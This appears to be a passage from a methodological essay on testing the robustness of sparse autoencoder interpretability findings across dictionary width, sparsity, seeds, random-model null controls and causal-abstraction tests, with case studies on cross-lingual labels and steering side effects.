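A test can show only that a claim survives across the dictionaries tried, and two nearly identical dictionaries make a weak test. Reporting where a conclusion changes is more informative than reporting only a pass or a fail. *On Decision-Valued Maps and Representational Dependence* (2026) proposes mapping which choices lead to the same discrete conclusion and where the boundaries between conclusions lie. For example, an analyst could report that a ranking holds up to 65,000 latents and reverses at 131,000.

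### A protocol

1. **Write down the claim, the tolerance and the dictionaries before seeing the results.** *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, gives a strict example. The researchers put their predictions, thresholds and scoring rules into code and stored a timestamped fingerprint of it. Only then did they train the networks for the final test.

2. **Vary the width twice, once with L0 fixed and once with reconstruction error fixed.** An analyst can't hold both fixed, because a wider dictionary usually reconstructs better with the same number of active latents. Leask and colleagues' widest GPT-2 dictionary, for instance, had the same L0 as one an eighth as wide but a lower error, and matching the errors would require lowering its L0. With L0 fixed, a changed finding may therefore be due to better reconstruction, and with error fixed, it may be due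 to fewer active latents. A change that appears both ways is more likely to come from width itself.

3. **Give wider dictionaries enough training data.** In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026), doubling the width raised the best explained variance by two to three percentage points, but the wider dictionary needed about twice as many distinct activations before it stopped improving. Training every width on the same small sample would mix the effect of width with that of undertraining.

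4. **Vary sparsity at each width.** Choi and colleagues tested their image-model dictionaries at three widths and three sparsity levels, nine combinations in all. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that raw L0 is not comparable across widths and also reports the percentage of latents that are active. This is the same as the percentage of tokens on which the average latent fires.

5. **Repeat each setting with several seeds, and look for latents with the same role.** *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) did this with four dictionaries. The main latent for what the paper calls "clean" signals had a counterpart that passed every control in three of the four. For an "auxiliary" role, only the original dictionary had a latent that did. If two seeds differ as much as two widths do, there is little evidence of a width effect. When the claim concerns an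 intervention, Li recommends reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect on the output as well as how many have similar directions.

6. **Scale cut-offs with width.** A fixed number of top latents covers a smaller share of a wider dictionary, which distorted Hatua and colleagues' overlap scores. A fixed percentage isn't a complete remedy either, so it is safer to show the result at several cut-offs.

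7. **Compare pooling rules.** For claims about passages, this means trying at least the mean, maximum and last token, and stating whether pooling came before or after the encoder.

8. **Report the whole range.** Social scientists call a similar practice multiverse analysis, in which they repeat an analysis across all the reasonable ways of processing the data. *IPMAN* (2026) describes a related method, extreme bounds analysis, which looks for the smallest and largest estimates. The extremes may come from poor dictionaries, so readers need to know which dictionary produced each one.

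Running the full protocol with just three widths, three sparsity levels and three seeds requires 27 dictionaries for one layer. Public collections reduce the amount of training needed, but some, such as Gemma Scope, do not vary the seed. An analyst who can train only a few dictionaries can still choose the ones most likely to overturn the claim.

### Serbian labels in a wider dictionary

Karne's June 2026 study of English, Russian and Serbian sentences includes several of these checks. Karne first compared active latents in Gemma 3 27B using dictionaries of 16,384 latents, then repeated the comparison with 262,144 latents and, separately, with a higher L0 at the original width.

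The four comparisons kept the same order in both checks, and a change of script still altered the active latents least. But overlaps were lower throughout in the wider dictionary, so the average overlap of 0.39 between English sentences and their Russian paraphrases is partly a result of the dictionary's width. The finding that these pairs overlap more than unrelated sentences do is better supported.

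These checks don't cover the study's main claim, which is that labels generalise poorly across languages. For that, Karne measured how often a latent with a label about content failed to fire on Serbian versions of a sentence:

| Layer | Missed in Latin script | Missed in Cyrillic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
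| 53 | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

The two scripts spell the same words, so a difference in meaning can't explain the growing gap. Labels from a different language model gave almost the same ratios, and the pattern also appeared in two smaller Gemma models. At layer 16, however, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 0.91 to 1.12, so even the direction of the gap is uncertain.

Karne did not repeat this test with the wider dictionaries. Tian and colleagues found that latents in very wide dictionaries miss more of the text they should fire on, so misses would probably rise in both English and Serbian. It is hard to predict whether the gap between the scripts would grow or shrink. A wider dictionary would also have different latents to test.

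### Steering side effects at two widths

Steering with a latent often changes more than the analyst intended. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict these side effects from properties that take little compute to measure in advance, such as how closely a latent's direction resembles its neighbours'. For 300 latents per model, Duan added the latent's decoder direction at the last token of various texts and measured stability and collateral. Stability is how consistently the model's output scores changed in the same direction. Collateral is the number of latents in a later layer that changed noticeably, divided by the size of the change in the output.

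Duan then replaced the 32,000-latent dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B with 128,000-latent ones from the same collection, Llama Scope. The model, layers, texts and steering strength stayed the same.

The side effects remained predictable with the wider dictionary. The rank correlation between predicted and measured values was higher than for predictions based only on how often a latent fires, by 0.451 with the narrower dictionary and 0.420 with the wider one. The advantage over predictions based on activation strength fell further, from 0.386 to 0.266. Both advantages remained positive, but only the first changed by less than the tolerance of 0.05.

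In a more practical test, Duan used the predictions to choose 25 "clean" and 25 "messy" latents and steered with them on new texts. These are the differences between the groups (clean minus messy), so good predictions should give positive numbers for stability and negative ones for collateral:

| Basis for prediction | Width | Stability | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All properties except activation strength | 32,000 | +0.009 (p = 0.28) | −0.072 (p = 0.0001) |
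| | 128,000 | +0.038 (p = 0.08) | −0.046 (p = 0.09) |
| Geometry of the latent's weights | 32,000 | +0.007 (p = 0.33) | −0.046 (p = 0.04) |
| | 128,000 | −0.015 (p = 0.67) | +0.016 (p = 0.40) |
| Direct effect on output scores | 32,000 | +0.015 (p = 0.07) | −0.020 (p = 0.33) |
| | 128,000 | +0.048 (p = 0.01) | −0.016 (p = 0.80) |

Duan decided in advance to call a result partial if one difference was significant and weak if neither was. By this rule, the result for the main set of predictors went from partial to weak because one p-value crossed 0.05. The change in label exaggerates the change in the result, since both differences kept their sign and, with 25 latents per group, the drop from 0.072 to 0.046 could easily be chance. The results for geometry are less reassuring because both differences changed sign.

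Duan also replaced the dictionary in the later layer, where collateral is measured, so the comparison changed the measurement as well. The original analysis counted disturbed latents among 1,024 frequently active ones. If that number stayed the same, it covered 3.1% of the narrower dictionary but 0.8% of the wider one. Keeping the later dictionary fixed while widening the first would separate the effect of widening the first dictionary from the effect of changing the measurement.

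At both widths, the best single predictor of the size of a latent's effect was the length of its decoder vector. This result survived for a fairly trivial reason: Duan added the vectors without rescaling them, so longer ones perturbed the model more, as would be expected in almost any dictionary.

### Agreement among biased dictionaries

A claim can hold at every dictionary width and still be false, because all the dictionaries were trained with the same objective, which is to reconstruct activations with few latents. If that objective tends to produce certain errors, they may appear at every width.

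*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated such a mistake with artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and the dictionaries had the correct width and L0. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. An analyst who compared these dictionaries would find the rare features missing from all of them.

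Testing different designs can expose some errors. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none. Repeated runs of BatchTopK alone might have hidden this problem.

A claim can be true even if it doesn't survive a change of resolution. The separate latents for letters and digits in base64 text reflect a real difference in what the model predicts, but Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary didn't separate the two. In such cases, it is accurate to say that the distinction appears above a certain width.

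### Random dictionaries and dead salmon

A null control applies the same analysis to something that should contain no finding. Korznikov and colleagues made such controls by fixing parts of the dictionary at random values and training only the rest. They compared these controls with ordinary dictionaries of 73,728 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Test | Fully trained | Decoder kept near random start | Random decoder | Random encoder |
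|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU, L0 of 160) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Probing with one latent (BatchTopK, L0 of 225) | 0.70 | | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact and preserving others (BatchTopK, L0 of 160 or more) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | about 0.63 |

Labels for the BatchTopK dictionary whose decoder stayed near its random start were also nearly as accurate (0.88) as those for the trained one (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't show that a dictionary has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

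The control with the best scores isn't very random, though. Each of its decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. This allows a direction such as $0.8r + 0.6v$, where $r$ is the random start and $v$ is any perpendicular direction learned in training. The latent can therefore have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, and its encoder had no such constraint. The controls with a fully random decoder or encoder did much worse at reconstruction and editing, so learning does improve scores on those two tests.

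The probing result is more worrying because a random decoder did as well as a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. Widening the dictionary makes such matches more likely, so the claim that some latent tracks a concept can hold at every larger width without being meaningful. Analysts therefore need a random control at each width.

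Controls can also be too weak. *PhysSAE* compares the similarity between seeds with the similarity between random dictionaries of the same size. In 768 dimensions, the nearest of 16,384 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14, so almost any real match would look strong by comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Random directions that follow the same pattern make a stricter control, which Korznikov and colleagues also tried.

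Another kind of control randomises the language model instead of the dictionary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper describes a similar result in the language model BERT with random weights. A probe trained on its activations could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

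A better comparison is therefore between the trained model and randomised ones, not between the trained model and chance. If an effect is larger in the trained model than in all of $B$ randomised models, the p-value is

$$\frac{1}{B+1},$$

which is just under 0.05 for 20 models. Different controls answer different questions. Randomising the whole network tests whether training matters at all, while randomising one block tests whether that block does.

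*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several controls take little compute, including shuffled labels and random rotations of the activations. For SAEs, rotation makes sense only if the dictionary stays fixed, because a newly trained SAE could learn rotated latents and do just as well. Retraining dictionaries on 20 random models at several widths would take a lot of compute, but even one random model can be informative. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, found that few latents from a random GPT-2 were stable.

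### Tests without a dictionary

Analysts can test some claims about a model without an SAE. For example, they can test whether layer 12 contains information about refusal by training a supervised probe on the raw activations. The probe's result doesn't depend on any dictionary's width, L0 or seed, but it does depend on the layer, the pooling rule and the labelled examples.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare this with human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from many brain areas, but only some of those areas predict how people categorise it. To test whether a model uses the information, an analyst can remove the raw activations' component along the probe's direction, or replace that component with its value from another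 prompt. If this has the same effect as ablating a latent, the finding is less likely to be a product of the dictionary.

The result of an intervention also depends on how the rest of the system reacts. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, whose singing breaks down immediately when researchers temporarily silence a certain brain region, but recovers after they permanently destroy that region. The immediate failure therefore doesn't show that singing requires the region.

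In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. For example, a paper might say a component "encodes" something when the experiment had only shown that changing the component changes the output. Removing the dictionary from an analysis doesn't correct this mismatch between wording and evidence.

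### When a coarse description is faithful

Causal abstraction gives a criterion for when a simple causal description is faithful to a more detailed one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes how to merge many small variables into a few larger ones. Roughly, the simple description is faithful if changing a large variable has the effect the simple description predicts, no matter which changes to the small variables produce it.

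Suppose two latents have activations $a$ and $b$, and an analyst merges them into one variable, $T = a + b$. The coarse description says that the output is $3T$. Consider two possible models:

| Activations | $T$ | Coarse prediction | Model 1: $3a + 3b$ | Model 2: $9a - 3b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 1,\ b = 1$ | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| $a = 2,\ b = 0$ | 2 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| $a = 0,\ b = 2$ | 2 | 6 | 6 | −6 |

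If $a$ and $b$ are always equal in ordinary text, the coarse description fits both models perfectly. Only an intervention that changes $a$ and $b$ separately shows that the description is wrong for model 2. The same test applies to a supernode or to a broad latent that splits in a wider dictionary. If the narrower latents have different effects, the broad latent is convenient for summarizing ordinary text but unreliable for predicting what interventions will do.

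In earlier versions of the theory, each small variable could belong to only one large variable. This works for counties but not for latents, whose directions overlap. Geiger and colleagues remove the restriction by first translating the activations into new coordinates without losing information, then merging those coordinates. An SAE loses information, so an analyst who uses one for the translation also has to keep its reconstruction error.

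The usual test for language models is an interchange intervention. Suppose that, in the coarse description, a model finds a state capital in two steps, from city to state and from state to capital. The analyst runs the model on a prompt about Dallas, but replaces its representation of the state with the one from a prompt about Miami. If the description is correct, the model should answer "Tallahassee". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted result, and it measures how well the description approximates the model. The analyst can repeat the test with groups of latents from several dictionaries, or avoid dictionaries by swapping part of the raw activation vector.

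*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that two incompatible descriptions can both score well. If the method for locating the variables is flexible enough, a description can score well even when the network doesn't work that way. This test therefore also needs controls with random networks and a limit on how complicated that method may be.

### Findings that are useful at one resolution

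Many researchers would object that a finding doesn't have to survive a change of dictionary to be useful. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version of this view from Nanda and colleagues, who propose judging interpretability by its results on well-chosen practical tasks. If suppressing 50 latents in a particular dictionary makes Llama forget an author and little else, a developer may not care whether the same approach works with a narrower dictionary.

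Not every result needs to survive a change of resolution. A claim about what one dictionary can do is complete once it names the dictionary and the task. It needs more evidence when someone uses it to draw conclusions about the model or applies it under new conditions. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out explanations under which a method would pass the test but fail later. They cite findings that probes built on SAE latents can fail on new kinds of data. Tests of usefulness also need null controls, because a random dictionary might do equally well.

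How much has to stay the same also depends on the task. According to Joshi and colleagues, a yes-or-no classifier allows any reversible linear change to the representation, because such a change preserves whether a flat boundary can separate the two classes. Steering may need only the right group of directions, so a subspace that recurs across seeds could be enough even if its individual latents don't recur. Editing individual facts requires the individual units, so anyone doing it would have the most reason to check those units in another dictionary.
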